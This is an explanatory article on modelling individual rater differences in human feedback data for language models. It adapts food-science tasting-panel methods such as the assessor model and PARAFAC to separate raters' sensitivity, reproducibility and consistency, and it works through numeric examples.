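# Modelling individual rater differences in sensitivity and consistency in human feedback data

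## Human feedback data and the people who produce it

Human feedback data are records of people's judgments about what AI systems produce. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect hundreds of thousands of these judgments to train models towards answers that people prefer and to compare models. The people who make the judgments, called raters, differ in sensitivity (how much their judgments change when quality changes), reproducibility (how closely they repeat a judgment of the same item) and consistency (whether they apply the same standards as other raters). Food scientists have long faced the same problem with tasting panels and have studied it with multi-way factor models since at least the 1990s. How well these factor models work for AI feedback depends first on the form of the data and on who supplies them.

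### Scores and choices

Feedback takes two main forms. A rater may score a single answer on a scale, often separately for several attributes, or may read two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and choose the better one. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a corpus that contains both. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, language quality, safety, fairness, verbosity, coherence and helpfulness. In a separate task, they ranked four answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the team converted each ranking into six pairwise choices.

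Raters can also indicate how much better one answer is than the other. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters scored each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

Most training methods need choices between answers, so developers sometimes convert scores into choices. The PLLuM team averaged each answer's seven scores and marked the answer with the higher average as preferred. They also split each pair of scored answers across different annotators to keep the scores independent, which seems to mean that each annotator scored only one answer in the pair. If so, the label depends partly on severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower than others do, and the better answer may lose because a harsher rater scored it. Only 2,307 of the corpus's 57,374 pairs came from scores, so the harm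 here is probably small.

### From judgments to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to predict which outputs people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure. Developers take an existing language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that produces a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They then go through the recorded choices and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the answers that raters chose. Finally they train the chatbot itself to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. To turn rewards into probabilities they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

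$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a one-unit lead gives 0.73, and a two-unit lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

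The formula includes the two answers but not the rater, so it assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all annotators share one preference mechanism. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states more directly that the model treats all annotators as identical, with the same noise in their choices. When two raters disagree, a developer who fits this model treats their answers as noisy readings of a single true preference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) documents this practice across the standard literature.

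Pooling ratings makes the best use of expensive data when raters are interchangeable, because their errors are then independent and tend to cancel. It causes problems when raters are not interchangeable.

### What an average hides

Suppose two raters score the same three outputs, of which the first is the worst and the third the best.

| Case | Rater A's scores | Rater B's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
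| The raters agree | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Only A responds to quality | 3, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| A and B pull in opposite directions | 2, 5, 8 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |

The average is the same in every row, so a developer who sees only the last column would conclude each time that people mildly prefer the third output. But in the middle row, one person strongly prefers it and the other has no view. In the bottom row, training towards the average would please A and annoy B.

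The same is true of choices. If rater A picks the first of two answers 90 percent of the time and rater B picks it 50 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 70 percent, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward difference of about 0.85. The formula gives 2.2 for A's choices alone and zero for B's. If B instead picks the second answer 90 percent of the time, the pooled difference is zero, as though the two answers were equally good.

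In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied scores from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a corpus of conversations between 1,500 people and a range of language models. Some raters compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline, so a single pooled fit matches no individual. Giving each rater a separate slope and baseline cut the typical error in predicting held-out scores by 8.6 percent, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Much of that improvement came from the baselines, which capture severity, and a smaller part came from the slopes.

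Filtering and averaging can also remove disagreement before anyone fits a model. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Judgments of +1, +1 and −1 become zero, meaning "equal", and the team left pairs scored zero out of reward-model training. They also discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgments lay more than two points apart. They report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit the filtering for part of it.

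Differences between raters may not show in the final result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers' and screened experts' judgements of the same 10,461 pairs of answers in the MultiPref corpus. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models behind the answers in the same order. This is only limited reassurance, because a ranking of six models has little room to change. A disturbance of the same kind reorders a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86.

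### Panels, contractors and crowds

The people who make these judgments fall roughly into three kinds. A trained panel is a small group of people who learn a shared vocabulary and then each score every item on every attribute. Contract annotators work on a labelling project with some instruction and supervision. Crowd annotators join through an open platform, receive little training, and each judge a small share of the items. These categories can overlap, and the entries below describe common practice.

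| | Trained panel | Contract annotators | Crowd annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tens to hundreds of hours | Often a qualification test and a practice round | Little beyond the task instructions |
| Shared vocabulary | Agreed in discussion, often with reference samples | Written guidelines from the developer or vendor | Short instructions, or each person's own taste |
| Share of items judged | All | Often well under 1 percent | Often well under 1 percent |
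| Repeats by the same rater | Usual | Rare | Rare |
| Raters per item | The whole panel, about 8 to 12 | Often one to five | Often one or two |

Preparing a sensory panel can take a lot of work. Gagliano, Tura and colleagues (2025) used nine assessors to evaluate ten cheeses in *Sensory and Instrumental Characterization of Parmigiano Reggiano Protected Designation of Origin Cheese*. All nine had earlier training on other foods. In four sessions of open discussion, they tasted samples, proposed descriptive terms, removed redundant ones and settled on 13 attributes. Where they still understood a term differently, the researchers prepared a reference standard to taste or look at. The assessors practised rating intensities in 13 further sessions of about an hour each, and the researchers used software to check the panel's performance. Other panels have even more experience. The eight assessors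 in *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı* each had at least 300 hours of training.

Such a panel leaves few gaps in its data. In *Hybrid Spreadable Cheese Analogues with Faba Bean and Mealworm (Tenebrio molitor) Flours*, eight semi-trained panellists rated five samples on nine attributes in each of three sessions, giving 1,080 scores if none were missed. The three sessions matter as much as the eight panellists, because only repeated ratings of the same sample can distinguish a rater's settled opinion from a slip. *Novel Perspectives for Sensory Analysis Applied to Piperaceae and Aromatic Herbs* obtained repeated ratings by serving one sample twice in each session, at random.

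Recruiters of contract annotators rely more on selection. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that the researchers behind InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The PLLuM team had 70 applications for its external posts and chose people partly for their agreement with expert answers. Everyone then annotated 100 samples that experts had already labelled and received individual feedback. Only those who agreed with the experts closely enough went on to the real task.

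For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling platform, paying them 28 to 90 US dollars an hour. They told these raters to rely solely on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. Training consisted of ten practice tasks, some of which were attention tests where only one answer was relevant to the prompt. The team removed more than 350 people who failed its various checks, but nobody for having unusual preferences.

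Selecting raters for agreement removes some of those who judge by other standards, so the differences that remain understate those among the public. The policy of Zhang and colleagues keeps these differences, but without a common vocabulary, two people who choose the same answer may have quite different qualities in mind. Ratings can also vary with the company that hires the annotators. Wang and colleagues used two vendors, and one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm judgments near −2 or +2, while the other's gave ratings clustered around zero. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

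Crowd annotators are the least prepared of the three. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) contrasts the raters of AI output, whom developers recruit through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or annotation companies, with the career raters who mark school and university tests. Testing companies have large, well-trained pools, so a few unusual raters do little damage, but the pools that rate AI output are smaller and less motivated and lack this protection.

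For anyone who wants to study raters, sparse data are a bigger obstacle than poor training. The median participant in PRISM made 19 of about 27,000 comparisons, and each conversation had a single participant, so no two people judged the same item. In the corpus from Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator made 67 of the 233,319 comparisons, about 0.03 percent, but the corpus is unusual in including 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. HH, an older and widely used corpus from the AI company Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people and does not identify who made each one. Commercial developers tend to publish even less. For Google's Gemini models, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found only broad statements about best practice on how Google trained or screened its annotators.

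### The three-way table

Scores from several raters on several attributes form a three-way table, like a stack of sheets with one sheet per rater, a row for each output and a column for each attribute. The spreadable-cheese panel's table is complete, but in most AI corpora nearly all the cells are empty. OpenAI's published summary ratings, with 15 raters and four attributes, are closer to complete.

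The usual first step is to average the ratings over the raters. Romano, Vestergaard and Bredie, in *Panel performance*, describe this as common practice in food research. It leaves a table of outputs by attributes, and the standard tool for analysing that table is principal component analysis, which finds attributes that rise and fall together. Bro and Smilde (2014), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the method with 14 chemical measurements on 44 red wines. Wines with more ethanol also tend to have more glycerol, so one new variable can replace both with little loss of information. Such a variable is a factor, an unobserved quality that explains why several attributes move together.

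With $x_{ij}$ for the score of output $i$ on attribute $j$, after subtraction of that attribute's mean, the model is

$$x_{ij} = a_{i1}b_{j1} + a_{i2}b_{j2} + \dots + e_{ij}$$

Each product belongs to one factor. The loading of output $i$ on the first factor, $a_{i1}$, measures how much of that factor the output has. The loading of attribute $j$, $b_{j1}$, measures how strongly the attribute reflects the factor. (Most textbooks call the $a$ values "scores", which is confusing when raters also give scores.) The last term, $e_{ij}$, is the residual, the part of the score that the factors don't explain. Suppose an output has a loading of 2 on a single factor, and correctness has a loading of 0.8. The predicted correctness score is then 1.6 points above the mean. If the actual score is 1.9 points above, the residual is 0.3. The analysis finds the loadings that minimise the sum of the squared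 residuals.

The loadings are not unique, because doubling every $a$ and halving every $b$ leaves the products unchanged. With two or more factors, one can also blend the factors with each other and undo the blending in the attribute loadings without changing the fit. Principal component analysis chooses one solution by convention, making the factors uncorrelated and putting the one that explains the most variance first.

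For the Parmesan panel, Gagliano and colleagues took the median score over the nine assessors and found two main factors. The first explained 38.7 percent of the variation and was related mainly to colour and to smells of milk and yoghurt. The second explained 26.4 percent and was related mainly to taste and texture. Because the median had already combined the assessors' scores, the loadings describe the cheeses and their attributes but not how the assessors differed.

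Bro, Qannari and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-way models for sensory profiling data*, argue that any model of such data has to deal with individual differences, because people inevitably differ in what they perceive and in how they understand the attributes and the scale. They extend principal component analysis to the full set of scores, arranged by rater, output and attribute. In PARAFAC (parallel factor analysis), one of the models they propose, each rater has a loading on every factor, as does each output and each attribute.

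## Sensitivity, reproducibility and consistency told apart

A loading for each rater is useful only if its meaning is clear. A rater's scores may differ from everyone else's because the rater notices less, judges inconsistently from day to day, or is judging a different quality. The remedy depends on the cause, so having a rater judge each answer twice and averaging the scores will cancel some of the error from inconsistency, but it won't help if the rater takes "helpful" to mean "short".

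### Three definitions

Sensitivity is how much a rater's judgments change for each unit of change in the underlying quality. A rater who gives a 3 to one answer and a 5 to an answer one unit better has a sensitivity of 2 points per unit. Sensitivity is specific to each quality, since the same person may react sharply to factual errors and hardly notice clumsy prose.

Reproducibility is how closely a rater repeats a judgment of the same item on another occasion. Measuring it requires at least two judgments, according to ASTM's *Standard Guide for Measuring and Tracking Performance of Assessors* (2018), a manual for leaders of tasting panels. With food, some of the variation may come from the samples, because two apples of the same variety are never quite identical. A written answer doesn't change between readings, but a rater who remembers the first score may simply repeat it.

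A rater is consistent if they use a factor in the same direction and with the same meaning as the other raters. Because this compares one rater with a group, data from a single rater cannot establish it.

The three notions come from Bro and colleagues' work on tasting panels. In *Monitoring panel performance within and between sensory experiments by multi-way analysis*, Romano, Vestergaard and colleagues applied them to two panels of nine assessors who tasted organic milk in the spring and autumn of 2007. On the main factor, the spring assessors agreed on the direction but differed in strength, and the researchers described three of them as the most sensitive. On the second factor, the assessors fell into two groups, which the researchers described as a lack of consistency. In autumn, a few assessors had loadings of the opposite sign to the rest, which the researchers called "disagreement"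 rather than a lack of consistency.

Their usage doesn't quite match the definitions above. A reversed loading is clearly a failure of consistency, because consistency includes direction. The difference between the two spring groups is harder to classify, but it looks more like one of sensitivity, because all the spring loadings on the second factor were positive and the groups differed only in how strongly they used it. The researchers also judged each assessor's variability from the residuals, which can be large for reasons other than poor reproducibility.

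### Two meanings of "consistent"

The vocabulary varies between fields and sometimes within a single document. In food research, "consistency" often means agreement with the panel. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for checking tasters, pairs the word with "validity" and uses it to mean scoring intensities as the other assessors do. It uses "reliability" or "repeatability" for scoring the same product alike each time. In much work on AI feedback, a "consistent" annotator is one who gives the same answer when asked again.

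A rater who always gives the best answer the lowest mark is perfectly consistent in the sense used in AI but inconsistent in the sense used in food research. Food researchers don't always keep to their own usage. For example, ASTM's guide introduces its repeatability check with the question of how consistent the assessors are.

Sources also use "reproducibility" differently. *Sensory analysis* (2021), an international standard for tasting panels, uses "repeatability" for an individual's own scoring and reserves "reproducibility" for comparisons between panels, or between one panel's evaluations under different conditions. But Romano, Næs and Brockhoff, in *The use of analysis of variance and three-way factor analysis methods*, use "reproducibility error" for an individual's failure to replicate a score, which is the sense defined above.

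### The assessor model

The simplest model that separates these differences handles one attribute at a time. Brockhoff and Skovgaard proposed it in 1994, and the idea came from farming. As Nonyane and Theobald (2006), in *Multiplicative Models for Combining Information from Several Sensory Experiments*, recount, agricultural statisticians already had models for plant varieties whose yields differ more in some growing environments than in others. Brockhoff and Skovgaard put assessors in the place of environments and foods in the place of varieties. Let $y_{ikm}$ be the score that rater $k$ gives to output $i$ on occasion $m$. Then

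$$y_{ikm} = \mu + \alpha_k + \beta_k v_i + e_{ikm}, \qquad e_{ikm} \sim N(0, \sigma_k^2)$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average over all scores. The level $\alpha_k$ is how far above or below that mean rater $k$ typically scores, so a severe rater has a negative level. The product effect $v_i$, so called because food researchers have raters score products, is how much better or worse output $i$ is than the average output. The slope $\beta_k$ multiplies the product effect and measures rater $k$'s sensitivity. The error $e_{ikm}$ is whatever remains. Its variance $\sigma_k^2$ differs between raters because some repeat their scores more closely than others, and a small variance means good reproducibility.

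The slopes and product effects, like the loadings in principal component analysis, have no natural unit, so an analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Nonyane and Theobald centre the slopes on 1, so a rater with a slope of 0.5 spreads scores half as widely as the typical panel member.

The model has no separate term for consistency. Each rater has only one slope, so the model can only enlarge, shrink or reverse the common pattern of product effects. A reversed pattern produces a negative slope, which Sipos and colleagues interpret as a misunderstanding of the scale. Any other departure from the common pattern goes into the error term, where it can't be distinguished from carelessness.

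To find such departures, an analyst also fits an ordinary analysis of variance, the standard method for comparing averages between groups:

$$y_{ikm} = \mu + \alpha_k + v_i + \delta_{ik} + e_{ikm}$$

The interaction $\delta_{ik}$ is a separate number for every pair of rater and output, so this model can reproduce any pattern of average scores. If it fits much better than the assessor model, some raters depart from the common pattern in ways a slope can't describe. Romano and colleagues use this comparison as a test of disagreement. The test needs repeated scores, because without them $\delta_{ik}$ can't be separated from the error.

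Their own data show how often raters differ after training. Nine assessors scored seven milks on twelve attributes, three times each. The assessors' scoring levels differed significantly on all twelve attributes, and the interaction between assessor and milk was significant at the 5 percent level on six. For metallic flavour, the milks' average scores didn't differ reliably (p = 0.14), but the assessors' patterns differed far more than expected by chance (p < 0.0001), so averaging hid differences that individual assessors reported.

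A later version, the mixed assessor model, splits the interaction into a part due to differences in slope and a part due to disagreement. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* applies it to 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of tasting data. Slopes differed significantly between assessors on 45.3 percent of the attributes. Allowing for those differences raised the share of attributes on which the products differed significantly, from 60.3 to 66.1 percent.

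Part of that gain may be illusory. In *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, Smilde and Næs (2023) worked out what various corrections produce when there are no real differences, partly by shuffling the scores of twelve assessors on 14 cheeses. They found that the mixed assessor model, which corrects for sensitivity but not reproducibility, can overstate the evidence for product differences when some assessors are less reproducible than others.

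### Five raters

In a small example, five raters score three outputs on a 7-point scale, on two occasions. The true qualities of the outputs are −1, 0 and 1.

| Rater | First occasion | Second occasion | Average score | Slope | Repeat error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 5, 6 | 3, 3, 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 |
| D | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
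| E | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each rater's average score is the mean of their six scores. The level $\alpha_k$ is this average minus the panel mean of 3.8, which gives 0.2 for the first four raters and −0.8 for E. With three evenly spaced qualities, the slope is the average score of the best output minus that of the worst, divided by 2. For C these averages are 6 and 2, so the slope is 2, the same as A's.

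The repeat error is the standard deviation of a rater's repeated scores for the same output. Rater C gave the worst output 1 and then 3, a variance of 2. The middle output got 5 and then 3, also a variance of 2, and the best output got 6 both times, a variance of 0. The mean variance is 1.33, so C's repeat error is its square root, 1.15.

Each of the other four raters differs from A in one respect. B is less sensitive, C less reproducible and E more severe, while D applies the scale backwards. Now suppose that a developer had only an agreement score, as is common in practice. Here are three such scores:

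| Rater | Exact matches with A | Average gap from A, in points | Correlation with the other four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| D | 2 of 6 | 2.67 | −1 |
| E | 0 of 6 | 1 | 1 |

E does worst on exact matching, despite ranking the outputs perfectly and being only a point harsher than A. D, who reverses the ranking, gets the same result as B and C. The average gap identifies D but can't distinguish B from C, although one needs to spread the scores more and the other needs to score more steadily. The correlation, calculated from each rater's average for each output, is perfect for everyone except D.

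Sipos and colleagues describe a better practice from the international standards, which is to report a correlation, a slope and an intercept for each assessor against the panel average. They add that the average should exclude the assessor being examined, whose own scores would otherwise inflate the correlation. The last column of the table follows that advice. But these three numbers don't include the repeat error, so C's would still go unnoticed.

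ASTM also warns panel leaders that the assessor who disagrees with the rest is sometimes the one most sensitive to the attribute, as A would be in a panel made up mostly of people like B. The guide therefore recommends looking at the pattern of disagreement. A and B put the outputs in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps, which usually indicates that they use the scale differently. The lines for A and D cross, which suggests that they understand or perceive the attribute differently.

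The result of the usual test of an assessor's ability to discriminate also depends on both the slope and the error. ASTM has the analyst check whether each assessor's scores differ between samples at the 5 percent level. C fails, with p = 0.09, despite having the same slope as A. B passes easily with half the slope, because B's scores never vary between occasions. The panel leader therefore can't tell from a failure whether to work on the assessor's slope or error.

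Nonyane and Theobald prefer to measure overall discriminating ability by the ratio $\beta_k / \sigma_k$, which they call precision. A rater with a slope of 2 and an error of 2 has a precision of 1, and a rater with a slope of 1 and an error of 0.5 has a precision of 2. The second rater separates good outputs from bad ones more reliably, even though the gaps between their scores are smaller. Nonyane and Theobald fitted their model to sweetness scores from 45 apple tastings by a pool of 14 trained assessors, and found that judging the assessors by slope alone, or by error alone, changed who appeared to discriminate best.

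Precision would be infinite for A, B and E, which is not believable. Two identical sets of scores don't prove that a rater never varies, especially when only seven scores are possible. Error variances of zero are a known difficulty with this kind of model, and Nonyane and Theobald mention an earlier data set in which many assessors had them. They used a Bayesian method that started from an expert's estimate of how much assessors usually vary and adjusted it using the scores, which prevents a short run of identical answers from producing an implausible estimate.

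### Severity, narrow range and accuracy

Even trained assessors can differ greatly in severity. In the apple study, their average sweetness scores differed by up to about 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although they generally ranked the apples similarly. These differences do little harm when everyone scores everything, because each product gets the same mixture of harsh and lenient judges. They matter more when an assessor misses a session, as the two researchers note, and they matter for the same reason in AI work, where different people score different outputs.

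Use of a narrow range is easy to confuse with low sensitivity. B may see less difference between the outputs than A does, or may see the same difference but dislike giving extreme scores. The slope is 1 in either case. *Application of Rasch analysis in sensory difference testing* (Ariakpomu, 2025) lists use of a limited part of the scale and excessive severity as separate faults, and notes that an analysis of averages may adjust for such effects without showing which assessors are responsible. Low sensitivity can also lead a rater to use a narrow range. ASTM describes assessors who can't detect an attribute and hide this by staying within a "safe scale range".

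Scores on several attributes help to separate a rater's scoring habits from their perception. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits each slope into two factors, a general tendency to spread scores and a specific sensitivity to the attribute. If B's slopes are half the panel's on correctness, coherence and helpfulness, the general tendency is the more likely explanation. If only the slope on correctness is low, B probably misses factual errors.

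In 187 sets of tasting data, people over sixty and smokers spread their scores less than others did, whichever sense was involved. Smoking might well dull taste and smell, but it is unlikely to affect how people judge a food's appearance, so the result suggests a difference in how people use the scale. It isn't conclusive, because someone who pays little attention would also have low slopes for every sense.

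Precision is a second way to tell whether a rater perceives smaller differences or only reports them as smaller. Suppose A and B perceive the outputs equally well, with the same small day-to-day fluctuations, but B halves every difference before writing it down. B's slope and error are then both half of A's, so their precision is equal. If B instead perceives smaller differences, the slope falls but the error need not, so precision falls too. The method works less well on a short scale, where rounding to whole points adds error unrelated to perception.

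Accuracy is closeness to a correct answer, so measuring it requires a standard from outside the panel. Food researchers can sometimes create one. In a procedure that Sipos and colleagues describe, a panel leader prepares drinks with known amounts of sweetener, asks an assessor to put them in order, and compares the result with the true order. Some AI tasks, such as checking a sum, also have an outside standard. Helpfulness usually has none, and the assessor model can't supply one because its product effects are estimated from the raters' own scores.

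The five raters' slopes average exactly 1, so the model's product effects happen to equal the true qualities. Without D, the average slope would be 1.75. Rescaling that average to 1 would lower A's slope from 2 to 1.14 and B's from 1 to 0.57, even though neither rater's scores had changed. Only the two-to-one ratio between their slopes would stay the same. A rater's measured sensitivity therefore depends on who else is on the panel, and slopes from different panels aren't directly comparable.

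The sign of a rater's slope also depends on the other raters. If four out of five raters scored as D does, the estimated product effects would reverse and A would have the negative slope. A consistent rater is one who agrees with the majority, which can be wrong. If nearly everyone on a project mistakes confident writing for correct writing, the few who check the facts will appear inconsistent.

### Hard cases

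A rater who gives every output a 4 has zero repeat error and zero slope, and so is perfectly reproducible but completely insensitive. Consistency doesn't apply, because constant scores have no direction and their correlation with other raters' scores is undefined. A developer who kept only raters with high self-agreement would keep this one and might drop C, whose averages over the two occasions are identical to A's.

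Rater F understands "helpful" as "brief". The middle output is the shortest, so F scores the three outputs 3, 6 and 3 on both occasions. F is perfectly reproducible and clearly responds to something, but F's slope on the quality the other raters have in mind is zero because the best and worst outputs get the same score. The assessor model therefore predicts a 4 for every output, and the squared differences between F's scores and that prediction add up to 12, compared with 4 for C. Judged by residuals, F would appear more erratic than C, even though F never changed a score and C changed two out of three.

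The repeated scores reveal the mistake, since a careless rater would not have produced the same odd pattern twice. If F had scored each output only once, as most annotators do, the developer could not have told whether F was inattentive or consistently applying a different standard. Even with repeated scores, F's sensitivity depends on the quality being measured, and is zero for helpfulness as the others understand it but high for brevity.

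Poor reproducibility can be misleading too. Suppose a rater scores three outputs 3, 5 and 7 on Monday and 2, 4 and 6 on Friday. The repeat error is 0.71, but it comes entirely from a change in severity, because the gaps between the outputs are the same on both days. Brockhoff and Skovgaard's full model for repeated scores includes a term for the occasion, which accounts for a shift shared by the whole panel but not for one rater becoming stricter.

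Sometimes a rater looks unreliable because of someone else's mistake. In the apple data that ASTM uses as its worked example, one assessor's scores for the Braeburn and Top Red varieties appear to change places in the second session. The guide raises the possibility that somebody swapped the samples, and it recommends looking for such errors before calculating anything.

F's case is the most troublesome for AI feedback, because scores on a single attribute don't show what F was responding to. If F had also scored conciseness, the helpfulness scores would probably have followed it closely, showing that F read "helpful" differently. *Combining analysis of variance and three‐way factor analysis methods* (2015) extends the assessor model in this direction by relating each rater's use of the scale to how the attributes vary together, and works out the model's connection with PARAFAC.

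## How a three-way factor model separates the three

PARAFAC uses the scores on all attributes at once, which helps with raters such as F, who judge by a different quality from everyone else. The size of a rater's loadings measures sensitivity, their direction and pattern bear on consistency, and the residuals contain the evidence about reproducibility.

### The model

With $R$ factors, the model is

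$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{f=1}^{R} a_{if}\, b_{jf}\, c_{kf} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is the score that rater $k$ gives output $i$ on attribute $j$, measured from that rater's own average for the attribute. The output loading $a_{if}$, the attribute loading $b_{jf}$ and the residual $e_{ijk}$ mean the same as in principal component analysis. The new term, the rater loading $c_{kf}$, is how strongly rater $k$ responds to factor $f$.

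Suppose there is one factor, on which an output has a loading of 1.5 and correctness has a loading of 0.8. A rater with a loading of 2 should then score the output 1.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points above their own average for correctness. A rater with a loading of 0.5 should score it only 0.6 points above theirs.

If every rater loading were 1, the model would predict the same table for everyone, and the best-fitting loadings would be those from a principal component analysis of the averaged scores. Bro and colleagues treat this analysis and PARAFAC as members of one family of methods, which assume that factors lie behind the scores and that individuals differ. The methods vary in how they let individuals differ. In PARAFAC, raters can respond more or less strongly to a factor, but they all share the output and attribute loadings, so the factor itself is the same for everyone. PARAFAC2, a more flexible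 relative, relaxes this constraint. Bro and colleagues had in mind fixed-vocabulary panels, whose members all score the same list of attributes.

PARAFAC also uses fewer parameters per rater than the assessor model, which has a separate slope for each attribute. With twelve attributes and two factors, each rater has two loadings instead of twelve slopes.

### Reading a rater's loadings

Suppose that an analysis finds two factors, which the analyst names accuracy and style after the attributes that load on them most strongly.

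| Rater | Loading on accuracy | Loading on style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 |

Rater 2 is half as sensitive as rater 1 to both factors, perhaps only because rater 2 avoids the ends of the scale. That wouldn't explain rater 3, who is less sensitive than rater 1 to accuracy but more sensitive to style. Rater 3 is still consistent with rater 1, since both use each factor in the same direction. Rater 4 is inconsistent on accuracy, giving lower scores to more accurate answers, but agrees with the others about style.

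If two raters have loadings of 2 on a factor and everyone else is near zero, those two are responding to something that the others ignore or don't notice. The sign of a loading near zero is unreliable, because a small error can turn 0.05 into −0.05. A rater with either value is insensitive to the factor, not opposed to the panel.

### What the residuals contain

As F's case showed, large residuals can come from a steady rater whom the model describes badly as well as from an erratic one. With a single session, an analyst sees only the total. Repeated scores split it:

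$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} (x_{ijkm} - \hat{x}_{ijk})^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (x_{ijkm} - \bar{x}_{ijk})^2 + M(\bar{x}_{ijk} - \hat{x}_{ijk})^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of times the rater scores the output, $\bar{x}_{ijk}$ is the average of those scores, and $\hat{x}_{ijk}$ is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is repeat error and the second is misfit. Rater C's earlier total of 4 is all repeat error because C's average scores matched the predictions exactly. Rater F's total of 12 is all misfit.

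Misfit is rarely zero, even when the model is right, because an average of two noisy scores is still noisy. It is useful to check whether the misfit is larger than repeat error alone would produce, and which columns it falls in. PARAFAC gives "helpful" the same attribute loadings for every rater, so F's large residuals should be mostly in the helpfulness column, whereas a careless rater's would be spread over all the columns.

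Romano and colleagues propose an index that combines each assessor's sensitivity and reproducibility, much as Nonyane and Theobald's precision measure does. The error term in such an index should include only the repeat error, because otherwise a rater like F would be marked unfairly low.

Repeated scores can be put into the model in more than one way. In their comparison with analysis of variance, Romano and colleagues gave each serving its own row, so three servings of seven milks made 21 rows. Each serving then has its own output loadings, so if the whole panel notices something odd about one serving, the model treats it as a real difference. This makes sense for milk, which can vary from glass to glass, but for written answers, fitting the model to each rater's averages and calculating the repeat error separately would be better.

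### Fitting by alternating least squares

The standard fitting method dates from 1970, when Carroll and Chang and, independently, Harshman proposed it. Kolda and Bader (2008), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, a survey of such models, call it the "workhorse" algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of factors and guess the attribute and rater loadings, at random if necessary.
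2. Treat those guesses as correct and find the output loadings that minimise the sum of squared residuals.
3. Keep the new output loadings and the rater loadings, and find the best attribute loadings.
4. Keep the output and attribute loadings, and find the best rater loadings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit hardly improves.

Each step is easy because, once two sets of loadings are known, their products are just numbers, and finding the third set is an ordinary regression. With one factor, step 4 uses the formula

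$$c_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j x_{ijk}}{\sum_{i,j} (a_i b_j)^2}$$

For example, suppose three outputs have loadings of −1, 0 and 1, and two attributes, correctness and coherence, have loadings of 1 and 0.5. Three new raters have true loadings of 2, 1 and −2 and make no errors, so each score is the product of the output's, attribute's and rater's loadings.

| Output | Attribute | $a_i b_j$ | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
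|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correctness | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| First | Coherence | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Second | Correctness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Coherence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Correctness | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Third | Coherence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The denominator is the sum of the squares in the third column, 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.5. For rater 1, the numerator is 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 5, so the loading is 5/2.5 = 2. The numerators for the other two raters are 2.5 and −5, so their loadings are 1 and −2. All three loadings from the regression match the true values.

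Now suppose that rater 2 mistakenly gives the third output 1.5 instead of 1 for correctness. The numerator rises to 3 and the loading to 1.2. This changes the predictions for all four non-zero cells, so one wrong score leaves a small residual in each of them. The squared residuals add up to 0.15, compared with 0.25 if the loading had stayed at 1.

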